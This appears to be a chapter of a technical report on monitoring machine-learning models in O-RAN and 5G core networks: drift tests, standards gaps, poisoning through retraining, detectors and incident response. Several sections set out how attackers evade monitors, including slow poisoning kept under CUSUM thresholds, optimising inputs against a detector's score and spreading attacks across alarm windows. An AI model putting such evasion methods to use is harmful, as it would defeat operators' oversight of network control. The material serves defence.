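A laboratory can test a model only under the conditions it reproduces, and a live network keeps changing after the test. Phones get new software, engineers replace base stations, and a new stadium changes a district's traffic. Once the power-saving rApp is in service, the operator needs to record the model's inputs, its decisions and whether they were right, and to run statistical tests that raise an alarm when patterns in these records change.

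### What to record

The table shows what a record for the power-saving rApp might contain.

| Item | What the operator records | What a change may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Input distributions | Average, spread and extremes of the reported load on each cell, by hour and weekday, with missing and late reports | Drift, a broken data feed or false reports |
| Outputs | Which cells the rApp switches off, and how often | A model that now treats similar conditions differently |
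| Confidence | The probability the model gives to its chosen action | Unfamiliar conditions |
| Later-measured truth | The load that followed, and throughput in neighbouring cells | Falling accuracy |
| Resource use | Processor time, memory, time per decision | A software fault or an attempt to overload the model |
| Model version | Version, date, settings and the conditions it was trained for | Errors that begin with an update |
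| Data origin | The system that supplied each batch of live or training data | Errors confined to one supplier |

Every log entry needs a time and an identifier so that someone can later match a decision to its inputs and result. If errors rise on a Monday and the version changed on Sunday night, the update is the first thing to check. If the errors affect only cells whose reports pass through one database, it is better to start with that database.

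Missing and late reports should have their own entry. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), which reproduces 3GPP's rules for managing AI models, explains that a model trained on flawless data can learn to depend on a few precise inputs. When one of them goes missing in service, the model makes large errors, even if other inputs contain the same information.

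A link adaptation model makes decisions many times a second, so an operator cannot keep all its data. It makes sense to store summaries, a random sample of full inputs, and all inputs from the minutes around an alarm. The core network can already produce summaries. Under the Release 18 specification for the NWDAF, published by ETSI (2024), a function that requests data can ask for the average, variance, minimum and maximum instead of every report.

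The same specification has two features that can leave gaps in the record. A core function may store its reports until the NWDAF requests them, and may discard old ones when its storage is full. The data repository also deletes records at the end of a set lifetime, though it can send a warning first. The operator should set that lifetime to many months for a model that could do serious harm, because slow poisoning may take that long to notice.

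An attacker who can edit a model's records can hide the attack. The O-RAN ALLIANCE requires security logs to have time stamps, restricted access and protection against tampering. An operator would be wise to protect its model records in the same way.

### When the truth arrives late or never

Operators can check a link adaptation model's prediction within milliseconds, because the phone either decodes the transmission or doesn't. They have to wait an hour to check a forecast of the next hour's load. Some predictions can't be checked at all. For example, if the power-saving rApp switches a cell off because it expects little traffic, nobody can measure how much traffic that cell would have carried.

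When the true outcome is known only later, the operator stores each prediction and adds the outcome when it arrives. The operator should always report accuracy with the number of predictions still awaiting an outcome, because those may be the hard cases. A phone that loses its connection cannot report how bad the signal was, so the worst failures can be missing from the data used to detect them.

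In the meantime, the operator must rely on indirect signs. ETSI lists several that an NWDAF may use alongside measured outcomes: changes in the data from a source, earlier accuracy records, feedback from the functions that use the predictions, and comparisons between models that predict the same thing. A sudden disagreement between models means that at least one is wrong, but comparing them can miss a mistake they share.

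Confidence is a weaker sign, since a model can report high confidence and still be wrong on inputs unlike its training data. It is worth checking against any available ground truth. If the model is right only 70 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence, the operator should not use its confidence to decide which outputs to trust.

When normal operation does not show whether a model's output was correct, the operator can collect data to check a sample. For example, it could leave on a random 2 percent of the cells that the rApp wants to switch off and measure the traffic they carry, which uses a little extra electricity. The choice has to be random because engineers who pick the cells themselves will tend to pick the doubtful ones, and the result will not represent the rest. For an interference classifier, a specialist could label a random sample of recordings each week.

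Accuracy estimates from small samples are uncertain. If a model is right in 90 of 100 checked cases, its true accuracy could easily be 6 percentage points higher or lower. With 10,000 cases, the margin is about 0.6 points. A measured fall from 90 to 87 percent could therefore easily be chance if each figure comes from 100 cases, but is good evidence of a real decline if each comes from 10,000.

### A test for changed inputs

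Input tests need no truth at all, so they can give the earliest warning. A simple one, the population stability index (PSI), sorts the inputs into bands and compares each band's share with its share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

rᵢ is the share of band i in the reference period and aᵢ is its share now. The index is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that on ordinary Friday evenings, 50 percent of a district's load reports are below 20 percent load, 30 percent are between 20 and 60, and 20 percent are above 60. This Friday, the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. The index is then (−0.2 × ln 0.6) + 0 + (0.2 × ln 2), or about 0.24.

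A common rule of thumb treats an index above 0.25 as a large change and one below 0.1 as a small change. These limits don't account for how mobile traffic normally varies. It is better to calculate the index for many pairs of ordinary Fridays and set the limit at a value they rarely exceed. Both days in a pair have to be the same day of the week, because the normal difference between weekday and weekend traffic would otherwise raise an alarm every weekend.

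The operator should run the test on each important cell as well as on the district. If a fault swaps the reports of a busy cell and an empty one, the district's distribution stays the same, but the rApp may switch off the busy cell.

A change in a model's inputs does not always do harm. Traffic may double during a holiday while the model's forecasts stay accurate. It is more dangerous when the inputs look normal but the forecast is wrong. For example, a district's load at five o'clock may look the same as always, but since a stadium opened, a surge has followed at six. Only a test of accuracy will detect this error, because the inputs have not changed.

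Viavi Solutions, a maker of test equipment, combines several checks of this kind. Viavi's method examines whether data are intact, similar to the data the task requires, and varied enough, according to a meeting summary by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences. The company used it in four scenarios to validate measurements, find drift, judge whether data were fit for training, and decide when to retrain. The summary gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often the method would lead to unnecessary retraining.

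### A test for falling accuracy

A fixed limit on each day's error is slow to notice a moderate, lasting rise, because each day on its own may look like bad luck. The cumulative-sum test adds the small excesses together:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

In this formula, x(t) is the model's error at step t and m is its normal average error. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The sum starts at 0, never falls below 0, and triggers an alarm when it rises above h. It is convenient to measure all these quantities in standard deviations of the normal error.

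With k = 0.5 and h = 5, suppose errors rise by 1.5 standard deviations and stay there. Each step adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on average, so the sum rises from 0 to 5 and triggers the alarm after about five steps. That takes about five days if the operator measures the error once a day, or about 75 minutes if it measures every 15 minutes.

Measuring more often produces more false alarms. When errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 930 steps. That is one in two and a half years for a single cell measured daily, but about 100 a day for 1,000 cells measured every 15 minutes, which no team will investigate. Real errors also tend to come in runs, which makes false alarms more frequent. The operator should therefore run the test on its own past data before choosing h.

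A rise smaller than k does not make the sum grow steadily. If errors go up by 0.4 standard deviations, the sum loses 0.1 per step on average and keeps falling back to 0. Random variation will still push it over the limit roughly every 60 steps, but each alarm will look like an isolated chance event. An attacker who poisons a model slowly could keep the rise in errors within this range.

The choice of m matters even more here. Suppose slow poisoning raises the error by 0.1 standard deviations a week. If the operator recalculates m from the previous week's data, the test only ever measures a rise of 0.1, and after 20 weeks the error is 2 standard deviations above its starting level without any steady signal. If m stays fixed, the rise passes k after five weeks and the sum starts to climb. A second test with a smaller k would react sooner, but it needs a higher h to limit false alarms.

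No version of the test helps if the attacker also controls the figures used to check the rApp. When the same false load records supply both those figures and the rApp's inputs, the measured error may not rise at all.

### Drift in a real network

*LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2023) studied drift in more than four years of key performance indicators from a large mobile network in a major US metropolitan area. Operators routinely collect these service figures from their base stations, and the study trained models to forecast them. Drift appeared in many of the important indicators, regardless of the type of model, the amount of training data or the time interval.

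Retraining often on the newest data was not enough to eliminate the drift in this network, and it sometimes made the forecasts worse. One plausible reason is that recent data can be unrepresentative, so a model retrained on a few unusual weeks fits those weeks and loses the patterns it learned from earlier data.

The proposed method identifies the features and periods that contribute most to the error. It then drops some old data and gives extra weight to examples from the conditions where the model does badly. It consistently beat both retraining on a schedule and retraining after an alarm, and needed fewer retraining runs.

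These results come from one operator in one city, so the speed of drift may be quite different elsewhere. They are still strong evidence against treating retraining as a harmless default, because the models got worse without being attacked.

### How the NWDAF checks its own predictions

Release 18 describes how the part of the NWDAF that runs models and the part that trains them can work together to catch a failing one:

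1. The running part obtains a model from the training part and may state the accuracy below which checks should begin.
2. It makes predictions, then collects the measured values for the times they referred to.
3. If accuracy falls below a threshold, it can tell the functions that use the prediction to stop doing so for a set period.
4. It also notifies the training part, giving the size of the error and the number of predictions made. It can include network data from the time when the errors occurred.
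5. The training part decides whether the model has degraded. If so, it retrains the model or selects another.
6. It sends the new model to the running part, and may add a report on its accuracy.

Almost every step is optional. ETSI writes that an NWDAF "may have" the ability to check accuracy, and a function that receives a stop notice may keep using the predictions. The policy control function could then keep choosing quality settings from a forecast that the NWDAF has already found unreliable. Use can also resume when the set period ends, whether or not the model has improved. The NWDAF sends the latest accuracy figures at that point, so the operator can configure its functions to check them before resuming use.

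According to 3GPP's *Model Evaluation Metrics Enhancement* (2025), an NWDAF by default delivers predictions on schedule, with a confidence level, even if they fall short of the accuracy that the requesting function prefers. The function can instead request only predictions that reach that accuracy. The stricter option is probably better for a decision with a good fallback, such as fixed quality settings.

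A more basic problem with the accuracy figure is that the specification lets implementers decide which predictions count as correct. This is easy for a yes-or-no prediction, but for a load forecast one vendor may allow an error of 5 percentage points and another 10, so their accuracy figures are not comparable.

The share of correct predictions also does not reflect how large the errors are. Suppose four forecasts are wrong by 1, 1, 1 and 6 points, and another four by 1, 1, 1 and 37. With a tolerance of 5 points, both sets are 75 percent accurate. The average error is 2.25 points in the first set and 10 in the second, and only the second is likely to leave a cell badly overloaded.

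The same 3GPP document, a proposal for a February 2026 meeting, would let the NWDAF report such errors as a "loss value" from Release 20. The monitoring system has been in the standard since Release 18, but the proposal's backers, including Huawei, Nokia, ZTE and China Telecom, write that without the change, the quality of most analytics "can not be assessed properly". Until equipment supports such a measure, operators should calculate the average error themselves from stored predictions.

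Combining results from several areas can also hide a failure. The training part may calculate one overall accuracy across all the NWDAFs that use a model, weighted by the number of predictions. If a model is 98 percent accurate on 9,000 predictions in one area and 60 percent accurate on 1,000 in another, the overall figure is 94.2 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent on the overall figure, the poor accuracy in the second area would go undetected. The operator should set thresholds for each area.

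### Managing models across the network

The management specification covers the base stations and the management system as well as the NWDAF. It allows the system to retrain a model when drift lowers the model's performance below a threshold, which the operator needs to be able to set.

Each requirement is either mandatory ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"). Several of the most useful ones are mandatory. The system shall let an authorised user see a model's outputs, get an evaluation of its performance, send feedback on it, and find out which actions the network took in response to the outputs. With a list of those actions, the operator can avoid counting a forecast overload as an error when the network acted on the forecast and prevented the overload.

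ETSI also says the system should evaluate outputs by comparing them with later measurements and, if the network acted on an output, by checking network performance afterwards. The system can repeat this at intervals that suit how fast the network changes, and the operator may set the interval. For the power-saving rApp, a weekly check would be too slow in a district where events change the traffic every few days.

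Other functions are only recommended, including a register of model versions and their intended environments, control over when updates happen, and the ability to switch a model on or off. The register helps explain some apparent drift. For example, a model trained for a city centre where nobody moves faster than 30 km/h will do badly beside a motorway, and retraining it on more city data would not help.

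The word "shall" requires the equipment to support the function, but does not require an operator to use it, choose a sensible threshold or read the results.

### O-RAN's security monitoring

The O-RAN ALLIANCE requires continuous security monitoring. Equipment must raise alarms for abnormal resource use, keep counters that help detect attacks on authentication, and have both counters and alarms for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic.

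These would catch an intruder guessing passwords or an xApp that suddenly takes up all the processor time. A false load report uses no more resources than a true one, so it would trigger none of them. The February 2026 requirements also cover continuous monitoring of AI, but the alliance's summary mentions no accuracy measure or drift test. An operator should check the full text before assuming that a compliant product includes either.

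A separate study, which grew out of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's work on zero trust, is meant to settle which security data each part of an O-RAN network should collect. According to *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* (2025), the first version proposed solutions for only a few of the issues it identified, and its recommendations were a placeholder for later requirements. The next set of releases, in *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025*, did not include a new version of the study, but it did include an updated report on AI threats with a table of controls that the alliance recommends turning into binding requirements.

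The work was still under way in 2026. At a workshop, the O-RAN ALLIANCE and other standards experts concluded that monitoring across a whole network will require standard event messages and interfaces. Without these, an operator with four vendors may have to convert four alarm formats before it can compare the alarms.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is working on common methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning in future networks. In November 2025, it told other standards bodies that its draft Recommendation on these, Q.4081, had reached the consent stage of approval (ITU, 2025).

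The table sorts the main mechanisms by status.

| Status | NWDAF | 3GPP model management | O-RAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory for equipment | – | Access to outputs, performance evaluations and resulting actions; testing on request; a loading policy set by the operator | Alarms for abnormal resource use; counters for authentication attacks; counters and alarms for denial of service; security logs |
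| Optional or recommended | Accuracy checks, stop notices, retraining | Version register, update control, switching models on and off | – |
| Proposed or under study | Loss values for numerical forecasts | – | Wider set of security data to collect; standard event messages |

An operator could buy equipment that meets every mandatory item here and never receive a drift alarm. An operator that wants one has to specify in the contract which error the vendor measures, over how many predictions, for which areas, and what level triggers the alarm.

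### Retraining on poisoned data

Automatic retraining can build an attacker's false data into a model. Suppose a cell usually carries a 70 percent load on Friday evenings, and an attacker changes its load records to show 10 percent. The load-forecasting model behind the power-saving rApp still predicts 70 percent, so its measured error jumps to 60 percentage points. This triggers the accuracy alarm, and the system retrains the model on recent records. The new model predicts 10 percent, so its measured error falls to almost zero and the alarm clears, but the rApp then switches off a busy cell.

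This happens because the same false records trigger the retraining, supply the training data and are then used to evaluate the result. The standard procedures do little to separate these roles. In the NWDAF's procedure, retraining may use the network data sent with an accuracy warning, which come from the period when something was going wrong. The training part may discard poor-quality data and consider a rating of untrusted outside applications, but ETSI leaves the implementer to decide how to test quality.

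Validation does not solve the problem of false data either. ETSI explains that training and validation data are normally split from the same data set. If 5 percent of the records are false, about 5 percent of the validation records are too, and a model that has learned from the false records scores higher as a result. The later testing stage must use different data, but that data can still come from the same compromised database.

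Joint training with partners has a similar weakness. The NWDAF that coordinates the training can request the shared model's accuracy from each participant. The participant measures this on its own local training data, so it may report high accuracy even if that data is poisoned.

A frozen reference model is a copy of the last version that passed the full set of tests, and new data cannot change it. It receives the same live inputs as the current model but controls nothing. In the example, the frozen copy would still predict 70 percent after the retrained model had switched to 10. A gap of 60 percentage points on one cell, on one evening of the week, is a good reason for the operator to have someone check the records.

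The frozen model will also become outdated. If a shopping centre closes and the cell really becomes quiet on Fridays, the two models will disagree in the same way, but the new one will be right. The comparison shows which decisions retraining has changed, and someone then has to find out why. It also fails if false inputs mislead both models, so it cannot replace detectors for hostile inputs.

Trusted test data help identify the cause. They should come from sources that the suspected attacker is unlikely to control, such as signed measurements from the base station, readings that engineers take in the street, or traffic counts from a separate part of the core. The operator stores them separately from the training data, never trains on them, and lets very few people change them. They should include the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as busy evenings and match days.

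The operator can then compare the retrained model with the frozen one on both recent and trusted data:

| Retrained model on recent data | Retrained model on trusted data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Better | As good or better | Introduce it in stages |
| Better | Worse | Hold it back and check where the recent data came from |
| No better | As good or better | Keep the old model and look for another cause of the errors |
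| No better | Worse | Reject it |

Poisoning would produce the pattern in the second row, but so would out-of-date trusted data. An engineer can tell which is the cause by measuring the disputed cell directly. If the change is real, the new measurements go into the trusted set, and the old ones stay in a dated archive.

A model can perform well on trusted data and still contain a backdoor. A poisoned model may also behave well on every cell in the test set and badly on one that is missing from it. Random checks of live decisions can catch some of these failures because the attacker cannot know which decisions the operator will check. For example, the operator can leave on 2 percent of the cells that the model chose to switch off.

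Operators can enforce the comparison through the management specification, which lets them set a policy for systems that load new models by themselves. The policy specifies the minimum test performance and when models may be loaded. The operator can add a requirement that each model pass on the trusted data, have a person approve any model that affects many cells, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn. Link adaptation in a single base station might retrain without approval, since a mistake there slows only the phones nearby, but the power-saving rApp should wait for someone to review the results.

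## Distinguishing deliberate interference from ordinary faults

Suppose the power-saving rApp switches off a busy cell after reading a load record of 8 percent. An attacker may have falsified the record, the counter behind it may have frozen, or an update may have changed its units. The record may also have been right, and traffic may have surged afterwards in a way the rApp never learned to expect. The operator has to find out which happened because the remedies differ. Retraining, for example, may fix drift but can make poisoning worse.

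### Tracing a bad decision

A quick first step is to replay the decision by giving the logged input to the logged version of the model, with the same settings. If the model now leaves the cell on, either something changed the command after the model issued it, or the rApp was not running the version in the log. If the model switches the cell off again, an engineer replaces the logged load of 8 percent with the true load, measured elsewhere, and reruns the model. If the decision is now right, the input was at fault; if it is still wrong, the model is at fault, because of drift, poisoned training or a weakness it always had.

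The table shows what other evidence the engineer can look for.

| Evidence | Attack | Drift | Radio fault | Configuration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements | Contradict the model's input | Confirm the input | Confirm that the signal is poor | Often differ from the input by a fixed factor or delay |
| Impossible values | Rare if the attacker is careful | None | Rare | Common |
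| Who wrote the data | Sometimes an unexpected account | The usual source | The usual source | The usual source, often with new software |
| Timing | When a small change does the most harm | Over weeks or months | With bad weather, broken equipment or a new transmitter nearby | Soon after a change |
| Neighbouring cells | Often normal | Often change too | Change if they share the antenna, frequency or area | Change if they share the software or settings |

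The engineer could compare the load record with an independent measurement, such as the traffic that the core network delivered to the cell. The two figures must be collected separately. If the management system calculates both from one counter, they will agree even when the counter is wrong. A disagreement proves that one figure is wrong, but not that anyone falsified it. If the load record is always a tenth of the true value, a unit error is likely, and if it has not changed for an hour, the counter has probably frozen.

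A reported value can look physically impossible without having been faked. The timing advance, for example, sets how early a phone transmits so that its signal arrives on time, so it depends on the phone's distance from the base station. In a common 5G configuration, one step corresponds to about 39 metres. If the value jumps by ten steps in a second, the phone would have had to travel at about 1,400 km/h. An attacker could have faked the value, but the signal could also have switched to a longer path by reflecting off a distant building.

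Other values are impossible only in combination. *Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (2025) compares channel quality with the amount of data in each transmission, and a phone's transmitted energy with its allocated share of the channel. It marks a sample as inconsistent if no single normal transmission could plausibly have produced it. These checks can reveal tampering because someone who falsifies one measurement may forget to change the related ones.

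The access log shows which account wrote the record, but its reliability depends on how well the controller protects its database. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) assumes a malicious xApp with full access to the shared data store, citing earlier findings that O-RAN databases lack robust authentication. The xApp replaces characters in genuine messages with others that look almost the same. An engineer reading the messages on a screen might not notice the change, so the log should keep the exact data as well as the writer's identity.

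Data written by a known account can still be part of an attack. In *KPI Poisoning*, an attacker sends the controller false reports by intercepting and altering real ones on the way or by compromising the base station that sends them. If the base station is compromised, the log shows the right account writing at the right time.

Timing can mislead too. If errors begin minutes after an update, the update is the likely cause, but an attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can strike at the same moment. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection in computer networks, warns that attackers may exploit existing drift to escape detection, and that a badly chosen model update can erase attack patterns a detector had already learned.

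Comparing a cell with its neighbours helps separate a real change in demand from a false report. When a football match ends, load rises in several cells around the stadium. If one cell reports a sudden drop while phones nearby behave as usual, the engineer should suspect its report. However, a change in more than one cell can still be deliberate, because a jammer may affect several neighbours and an attacker with a stolen administrator account may change them all.

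### Telling a signalling storm from a crowd

Giustini, Lacava and colleagues (2026) used several of these clues in *StormShield* to tell an attack from ordinary high demand. When a phone connects, it sends a request, the base station replies, and the phone confirms. In the attack, a device sends one request after another under changing temporary identities and never confirms. The base station reserves memory for each request until it has no room for genuine phones. A crowd arriving by train also produces a burst of requests, but most of those phones finish connecting.

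The researchers' xApp counts messages in 100-millisecond periods. If it counts more than three requests and fewer than a quarter lead to a confirmation, it examines the timing advance and signal strength of recent requests. A dense cluster of similar values suggests that one device in one place sent the requests. The base station then rejects new requests that match the cluster.

The team tested this over the air with two kinds of base-station hardware. Across five combinations of hardware and attackers, with 12 attack runs in each, the xApp stopped the attack in 92 to 100 percent of runs, taking 106.5 milliseconds on average. It raised no false alarms in an equal number of normal runs, although 12 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 percent.

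In 17 to 25 percent of the attack runs, the xApp also blocked the legitimate phone, usually because the phone's signal resembled the attacker's. Detecting an attack is therefore easier than working out which device is responsible.

The results also depended heavily on the thresholds. When the researchers lowered the request threshold from three to one, false alarms rose to 14 percent. When they also treated any unfinished connection as suspicious, every normal run caused a false alarm. A threshold of ten requests avoided false alarms but missed 71 percent of attacks. These tests used one ordinary phone, so an operator would have to set new thresholds for a station platform with a thousand phones.

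### Detectors and attackers who know them

A detector's published results may come from tests in which the attacker did not know the detector existed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten detection methods and set out three levels of attacker knowledge that testers can still use. The attacker may be unaware of the detector, know its type but not its parameters, or know everything about it.

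An attacker with full knowledge can look for an input that fools the model and the detector together. In one common form, the attacker chooses the change δ that maximises:

L(f(x + δ), y) − λD(x + δ)

L is the model's error, D is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors that appear effective can fail once the attacker includes their score in this way. It recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack fooled the model, because a detector may look good only because the attacks were weak.

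**Input anomaly detection** learns what normal measurements look like and flags those that deviate. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector for networks in which different companies run different cells. In the attack it addresses, a malicious cell exaggerates the service it can offer so that a traffic-steering xApp sends it more phones, which earns the cell's operator more money. In a simulation with six cells and 50 devices, the attack raised the malicious cell's average number of phones from 4.3 to 10.6.

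The detector compresses each cell's recent measurements into a short code, combines it with the average code of the other cells, and tries to reconstruct the original measurements. A large error suggests that the cell's measurements do not fit the rest of the network. After training on 10,531 normal records, the detector caught every attacked time window in the test, with 95.8 percent of its alarms real and an overall accuracy of 99.2 percent. These figures imply that the false-alarm rate was about 1 percent and that about 18 percent of test windows were under attack. At the same false-alarm rate, if only one window in 1,000 were under attack, about 9 percent of the alarms would be real.

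An attacker can get past this kind of detector by keeping each change within the normal range or by shifting the measurements slowly. An attacker who controls several cells also changes the average that the detector compares each cell with.

**Comparing several models** can reveal disagreements that the operator should check, such as when three models recommend leaving a cell on and one recommends switching it off. But models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, just as the copies that Gajjar and colleagues trained shared weaknesses with the original. The comparison is stronger when the models use different measurements, because an attacker then has to falsify more than one source.

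*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) points out that an attack on a system with a drift detector has to beat both the detector and the classifier. However, drift detectors built with machine learning may have weaknesses of their own, so an operator should include them in its attack tests.

**Cross-checks between layers** compare radio measurements with the base station's scheduling decisions and the traffic that follows. To pass them, an attacker needs a consistent set of false values, which is hard for someone who can change only one field but much easier for someone who controls the base station that reports all of them. The checks may also miss jamming, because a jammer that degrades the signal lowers both channel quality and throughput, so the measurements are accurate and consistent with each other.

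**Monitoring of application behaviour** records which data each xApp or rApp reads and writes, which commands it sends, and how much processing time it uses. It should raise an alarm if a traffic-steering xApp suddenly starts writing load records. Monitoring can reveal code that stayed dormant during installation checks. However, an attacker who knows the application's usual profile can stay within it, for example by sending the normal number of handover commands but choosing the wrong phones. Genuine updates also change the profile, so the operator has to renew it after each one without accepting malicious behaviour as normal.

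Attackers can also hide from a detector with a limited memory by sending harmless queries between the hostile ones. In experiments reported in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), attackers who sent enough harmless queries succeeded almost 100 percent of the time. The extra queries made the attack more expensive and slower, which gives a defender more time to notice it in other ways.

### A runtime defence for the near-real-time controller

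In *Toward a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2026) combine three safeguards because no single one covers every route into the controller. They divide threats into those that arrive in messages, those that falsify data and those that change an application's control logic. They assume that the controller platform itself is trustworthy.

| Threat class | Safeguard | Detection in the tests | What may get past it |
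|---|---|---|---|
| Messages: a valid-looking message contains a pattern that exploits a software flaw | A search for the signatures of 100 known attacks | 100% | A new or reworded attack |
| Data: someone falsifies measurements before they reach the controller | A neural network that examines sequences of measurements from each device | 97.99–99.40%, with false alarms on 0.01–0.02% of genuine records | Slow poisoning |
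| Control logic: someone changes a running xApp | A check of the xApp's code in memory | Every code injection | Malicious code outside the checked memory |

The perfect score for messages does not show how well the safeguard detects unfamiliar attacks, because the tests used the same 100 attacks that it searches for. The tests do show that the search works quickly, adding an average of 0.13 milliseconds to a regular measurement report.

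For the data tests, an emulator produced reports of throughput, packet counts and channel use from 50 devices across three base stations. The attacker multiplied the average and spread of selected devices' figures by 1.2 to 1.5. The neural network, an LSTM, is a type suited to sequences and processed ten records at a time. Three other designs also detected more than 97.9 percent of false records. The fastest of these needed a third of the LSTM's processing time but had more false alarms.

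Those false-alarm rates are likely to be higher on a live network, because the emulator did not reproduce fading, interference or other radio effects. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that these effects appear to the controller only as variations in the measurements. The experiment therefore shows that the detector can distinguish false reports from regular traffic, but does not show that it can distinguish them from radio faults. An operator should repeat the test with recordings of storms, antenna failures and ordinary interference.

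To check the xApp's code, the controller sends the xApp a random number, which the xApp combines with its own code to calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint. The controller does the same calculation with a trusted copy of the code and compares the results. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The check took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte of code, and the researchers ran it every five seconds.

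In a follow-up with Nokia, *rApp/xApp Attestation*, Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026) identified the limits of this check. It detected changes to existing code and the injection of new code, but missed changes elsewhere in memory. They had to exclude memory that an xApp may legitimately change while it runs. An AI model's parameters may be stored in that memory, so an attacker could alter the model without changing the surrounding code. The operator should therefore check the model file separately. The hash also cannot reveal an xApp that was malicious when delivered, because the trusted copy would contain the same code.

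The message and data safeguards together delayed measurements by 7.0 to 8.1 milliseconds with 50 devices and by 73.6 to 79.5 milliseconds with 500. The neural network caused almost all of the delay. The xApp in this test still finished on time because it worked in one-second cycles and was idle for much of each cycle. The delay would be too long for a control loop of 10 or 50 milliseconds. The design lets the most urgent xApps read the raw reports instead, without this protection. The researchers expect the delay to grow roughly in proportion to the number of devices but have not tested more than 500.

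### Access checks while applications run

The zero-trust approach requires the controller to keep checking an application after installation. Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, describe its main principles as continuous verification and least privilege, which gives each application only the access it needs. They argue that operators cannot copy designs from office networks unchanged, because checks in a radio network must keep pace with its control loops.

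For each request, the controller could check which application sent it, whether that application may perform the action, and whether it passed its latest code check. O-RAN already supports part of this. According to Gajjar and colleagues, its access rules can depend on an application's role and on attributes such as its function or the situation it operates in. A traffic-steering xApp could then read load records but never write them, and move phones only in its own district.

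These checks also provide evidence for a diagnosis. If the log shows that an xApp tried to write load records an hour before the cell switched off, the engineer can investigate that xApp next. The attempt may still be innocent, for example if an update gave the xApp a new function and nobody adjusted its permissions.

Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues report that, as of 2026, O-RAN's security requirements did not include having a controller verify applications' code while they run, and O-RAN's study of zero trust contained no mechanism for doing so. Even with such a mechanism, access checks would not stop a compromised xApp from making harmful choices within its permissions.

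### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an xApp makes ten decisions a second in one cell, or 864,000 a day. An attacker manipulates 600 of them, one minute's worth. The operator's detector catches 99 percent of attacked decisions and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked decisions | 594 | 6 | 600 |
| Normal decisions | 8,634 | 854,766 | 863,400 |

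Only 594 of the 9,228 alarms, or about 6 percent, are real. Catching every attack would add only six true alarms, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise the share of real alarms to about 41 percent.

If 500 devices each send one report a second, the controller receives 43.2 million reports a day. At that volume, even the detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent produces about 4,300 false alarms a day.

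An operator can reduce the number by requiring several alarms close together. Suppose it divides the day into one-second windows of ten decisions, and the attack fills 60 of them. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least k false alarms in a normal window is:

P = Σ C(10, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 10

C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions out of ten. The detector would still flag almost all of the 60 attacked windows under each rule in the table.

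| Alarms required in a window | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,256 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 368 | 14% |
| 3 | 10 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.002 | Over 99.9% |

If five alarms are required, a given cell would have a false alarm about once every 480 days. Aizikovich and colleagues saw a similar benefit in their simulation, where a majority vote over several windows removed all false alarms.

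In practice, errors are rarely independent. If a lorry blocks a signal for several seconds, the detector sees the same unusual conditions in decision after decision and may be wrong every time. In the worst case, the 8,634 false alarms arrive in runs of ten that each fill a window. This produces 863 false windows against 60 real ones, which brings the share of real alarms back to about 6 percent. If only a tenth of the false alarms arrive in such runs, the share is about 41 percent. An operator can measure how often false alarms fill a window by applying its rule to old logs from days without a known attack. Missed attacks also come in runs, because a detector that does not recognise a certain manipulation may miss it in all ten decisions in the window.

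An attacker who knows the rule can spread the 600 decisions over the whole day, one every 144 seconds, so that no window contains more than one attacked decision. The day's alarms would rise by only about 7 percent, and a change in the weather could hide that. This works poorly for an attacker who needs a sustained effect, such as keeping a cell overloaded, but it works if one wrong decision is enough to switch a cell off.

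Evidence from another source can help more than further alarms from the same detector. Suppose the access log shows an unexpected writer for half of the attacked decisions but only one in 1,000 normal decisions. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, an unexpected writer will accompany about 297 true alarms and nine false ones, so about 97 percent of the alarms with both kinds of evidence are real. But a software update could cause both unusual inputs and an unexpected writer, so the engineer should check the change log before counting them as separate evidence.

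## Responding to alarms and revising the risk assessment

An engineer may need hours or days to find the cause of a bad decision, but the power-saving rApp chooses which cells to switch off every night. The operator therefore has to limit the damage before it knows whether the cause is an attacker, drift or a counter that has stopped updating. Once it knows, it has to correct the risk score it was relying on.

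### The order of response

Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026), in *C-RE-ACT*, point out that the O-RAN Alliance has not standardised a procedure for responding to incidents. They adapt a general one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: prepare, detect and analyse, contain and recover, then review. For an AI model, the operator has to fill in the details. A sensible order is:

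1. Limit the model's actions. The rApp keeps running but can't switch off any more cells.
2. Switch to the fallback, which here means turning all cells on. Stopping the rApp is not enough, because cells it has already switched off stay off until someone reverses the change.
3. Preserve evidence by copying the model file, its recent inputs, the access logs and the current settings.
4. Isolate the suspect application or data source.
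5. Restore a model known to be sound.
6. Return to service in stages.

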